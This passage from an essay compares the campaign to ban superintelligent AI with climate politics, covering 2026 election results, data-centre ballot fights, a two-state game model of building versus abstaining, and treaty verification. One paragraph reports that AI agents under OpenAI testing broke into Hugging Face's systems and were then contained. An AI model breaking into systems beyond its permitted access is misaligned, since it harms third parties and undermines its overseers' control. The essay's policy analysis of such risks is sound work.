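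Some Republicans are on the other side of this divide. Byron Donalds, the governor-elect of Florida, supported state regulation of AI although Leading the Future had spent more than $2 million on advertisements for him. Public First supported Celeste Maloy of Utah, who has a bill on testing AI systems for nuclear risks. Safety tests are a much weaker measure than a ban.

Trump gives Republican voters the strongest cue, and he has refused to slow AI down. The Associated Press reported in September that he vowed never to "stifle" it. That same day he and six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. The accord is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court. The Clinton administration's 1993 climate plan was also voluntary, and emissions kept rising.

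The accord's full name is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, and Trump has begun using "super intelligence" as another word for AI in general. A Republican who has picked up this usage might take a proposal to ban superintelligence as a proposal to ban all AI, including the program that helps him with his email. Opponents of cap-and-trade had to invent the phrase "cap and tax", but opponents of a ban may be able to rely on the president's wording.

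In the climate polls, Republican belief in warming fell fastest in the year when Democrats won control of the government and promised a cap. Democrats take over Congress in January 2027, and some of them have promised to go after AI companies. If the theory that voters react against the other party's leaders is right, Republican worry about AI should begin to fall in 2027, and the parties should begin to split. This won't be a clean test, because Trump will still be president and Republicans will have less reason to feel threatened by Democratic plans that he can veto.

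### Harms that people can see

Like a cap on emissions, a ban on superintelligence would have concentrated costs and diffuse benefits. A few companies and their investors would lose a great deal. Everyone alive and everyone born later would benefit from a lower chance of a disaster that has never happened, but nobody could identify a person the ban had saved.

Each victim of extinction would lose everything, whereas warming is a diffuse harm that takes a few dollars a year from each person. Harris relies on this difference when he says that "everyone can get behind" doing something about extinction. Whether voters see the difference that way depends on how likely and how near they think extinction is. A parent who puts the chance at one in a thousand may reasonably worry more about her job.

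The harms that moved voters in 2026 were closer to their daily lives. Voters rejected AI data centers in 40 of 41 ballot measures on election night, by Stan's count, and NDTV Profit counts 43 cities that restricted them. Miller and colleagues report that Sherrod Brown in Ohio and Gina Hinojosa, the governor-elect of Texas, drew on unease about data centers to defeat Republicans. HR NEWS's *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (2026) suggests that electricity bills mattered more here than abstract fears about AI. Critics of the AI industry could warn families about their power bills in 2026, as opponents of the climate bill could in 2009.

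Local opposition to data centers helps anyone who wants to restrict AI companies, but it may not help a ban much. A town that turns away a data center has dealt with its own noise and electricity prices, but the company can build in Wyoming or abroad and train the same system there. Supporters of a ban might gain allies from these fights, as Sanders evidently hopes, since he also proposed a moratorium on new data centers. But those allies might stop campaigning once their town has blocked its data center.

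The polls differ on how high AI ranked among voters' concerns. According to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*, 56 percent of voters in an exit poll called AI and data centers crucial or a major factor in their choice. Polls before the election had shown that people were wary of AI but did not rank it high among the issues that decided their votes. The way the question was asked probably explains much of the difference. People tend to say that a subject matters when asked about it by name, even one, like warming, that they rarely mention in answers to open questions. Both results also combine concerns about electricity, jobs and extinction.

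The summer of 1988 helped the climate campaign, and AI companies have provided a similar event for the campaign to ban superintelligence. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reported that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026), Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, argued that governments should act now "instead of waiting for another warning shot".

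An incident like this is easier to attribute than a heat wave, since investigators could trace the break-in to OpenAI's agents, but people can still draw opposite lessons from it. Miotti sees it as a sign that developers are losing control. Someone else could note that OpenAI found the agents, contained them and paused some of its training, and conclude that companies can handle such problems with better precautions. Small accidents may therefore build support for safety rules but not much for a ban.

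Campaigners have also set deadlines. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize for work behind modern AI, said in the autumn of 2026 that Congress had "maybe a year" to act. Short deadlines make a remote danger feel near, and they are necessary if Hinton is right. But if nothing terrible has happened by 2028, they will be awkward for campaigners, even though the danger could still be real.

### One builder is enough

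The argument that stopping alone is futile has returned almost unchanged. Weiss-Blatt ends her review by warning that while filmmakers give time to people who want to stop AI, the Chinese Communist Party is racing ahead. Zach Davis, a former software engineer who was at the San Francisco protest, says that if only Anthropic slows down, OpenAI will take the lead, and if only the United States slows down, China will. He concludes that the world needs a treaty, whereas the Global Climate Coalition used the same premise to argue against binding limits anywhere.

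Free riding works differently here than it does with emissions. Emission cuts are an aggregate-effort good, which depends on the sum of everyone's contributions. In the earlier example of ten countries, nine that cut still gain 6 each when the tenth does nothing. The economist Jack Hirshleifer (1983), in *From Weakest-Link to Best-Shot*, described weakest-link goods, which depend on the smallest contribution. He imagined a round island where each landowner maintains the dike along his own shore. The sea comes in where the dike is lowest, so one careless owner floods everybody. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, a world without superintelligence is also a weakest-link good, because a single builder can destroy it.

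This makes cheating more harmful to others but less attractive to the cheater. A country that builds a deadly AI would die along with the countries that abstained, whereas a country that keeps burning coal still benefits from other countries' emissions cuts.

Suppose two states can each build superintelligence or abstain. Each would lose 100 in a disaster. If only one builds, it gains 5 in wealth and power and the other loses 5. If both build, these effects cancel out. The risk of disaster is the same whether one state builds or both do. The table gives each state's expected result, with the loss from disaster multiplied by its probability.

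| Risk of disaster | What the other state does | Result if this state abstains | Result if it builds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | abstains | 0 | –5 |
| 10% | builds | –15 | –10 |
| 1% | abstains | 0 | 4 |
| 1% | builds | –6 | –1 |

At a 10 percent risk, the expected loss from disaster is 10, which is more than the prize of 5, so each state abstains if the other does. But if a state expects the other to build, it will face the danger anyway and does better to build too. Mutual abstention and mutual building are both stable, and which one happens depends on whether the states trust each other to abstain.

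At a 1 percent risk, each state does better by building, whatever the other does. Both therefore build and end up with –1, although both would have had 0 if neither had built. This is the same problem as in the ten-country example, and a promise to abstain gives the other state little assurance.

The game changes at a risk of 5 percent, where the expected loss from disaster equals the gain from building alone. If that gain were 30 instead of 5, only a risk above 30 percent would deter a sole builder. A government that expects superintelligence to bring military dominance might therefore build it even if it believes the danger is serious.

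In the example, a state that puts the risk above 5 percent should abstain if the chance that the other state will abstain is greater than 5 percent divided by the risk. Common Dreams reports that Hinton puts the chance of AI wiping out humanity at 10 to 20 percent. A government that applied his range to this example would need to be between 25 and 50 percent sure that the other state would abstain. At a risk of 6 percent, it would need to be 83 percent sure. Yudkowsky and Soares, who think disaster is nearly certain, would need to be only about 5 percent sure.

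The two governments may also disagree about the risk of extinction. One that puts it at 1 percent will build superintelligence regardless, and one that puts it at 10 percent will see this and build it too. A government that doubts climate science withholds only its own emissions cuts, but the government least worried about superintelligence decides for everyone. The dispute between people like Weiss-Blatt, who sees no evidence for extinction, and people like Yudkowsky therefore matters much more than the arguments over Gore's charts. By the time Congress voted, climate scientists had measured the warming and broadly agreed on its cause. AI researchers have no comparable measurements or agreement to settle whether the risk is 1 percent or 90 percent.

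The result also depends on the assumption that one builder creates the whole risk. That assumption fits Yudkowsky and Soares's view that nobody knows how to build superintelligence safely, since every builder would then fail for the same reason. If each project instead carried a separate 10 percent risk, two projects would carry 19 percent. A state whose rival was already building would lose 19 by building too and 15 by abstaining, so it would abstain even without trusting the rival. A partial ban would then be worth having, much as partial cuts in emissions are.

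A penalty can also help. At a 1 percent risk a lone builder gains 4, so the threat of a penalty greater than 4 would make abstaining the better choice as long as the other state abstains. Nordhaus's tariff on countries outside a climate club works the same way. MIRI's Article I would require members to "assist, or not impede, reasonable measures" against outsiders, but would not oblige them to punish outsiders. Yudkowsky has written that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data center with an airstrike. Such a threat might deter a small country, but it would risk nuclear war if made against China or the United States, so those two would have to agree before anyone could threaten the rest.

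### Checking that nobody is building

If abstaining depends on trust, inspections can do more for an AI treaty than for a climate one. Governments already know roughly how much coal and oil each country burns. Scher and colleagues make verification a key part of their plan because the parties would not trust each other. Large training runs need thousands of specialized chips and a great deal of electricity, so inspectors would have something to look for, and a limit on computing is easier to enforce than a ban on an undefined level of intelligence. (TechRadar notes that Sanders's bill would leave regulators to decide when improvements across many abilities had become unacceptable.)

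But the drafters admit in If Anyone Builds It's *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* that the thresholds are guesses. Computing power is also only a proxy for danger. As researchers find better methods, they can train an equally capable system with fewer chips, so a fixed limit would allow more dangerous systems every year. The MIRI plan would therefore restrict research as well, but inspectors would find it much harder to detect a few people working on an idea than a building full of chips.

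The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is an encouraging precedent in some respects, since nearly every country joined it and international inspectors check their reactors. But India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, North Korea left, and all four have nuclear weapons. The world has survived this, but by Yudkowsky and Soares's argument it would not survive four countries building superintelligence.

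After Trump met Xi Jinping in September 2026, Washington announced a channel with China for discussing AI incidents and a regular dialogue on AI, Axios reported. Neither limits what either country may build. The MIRI plan would also begin with transparency and confidence-building measures before any halt, so the channel could be the start of something like it. It could equally let both governments say they are dealing with the problem while their companies carry on. In November the protesters in San Francisco called on the two presidents, who were due to meet again days later in Shenzhen, to negotiate a ban.
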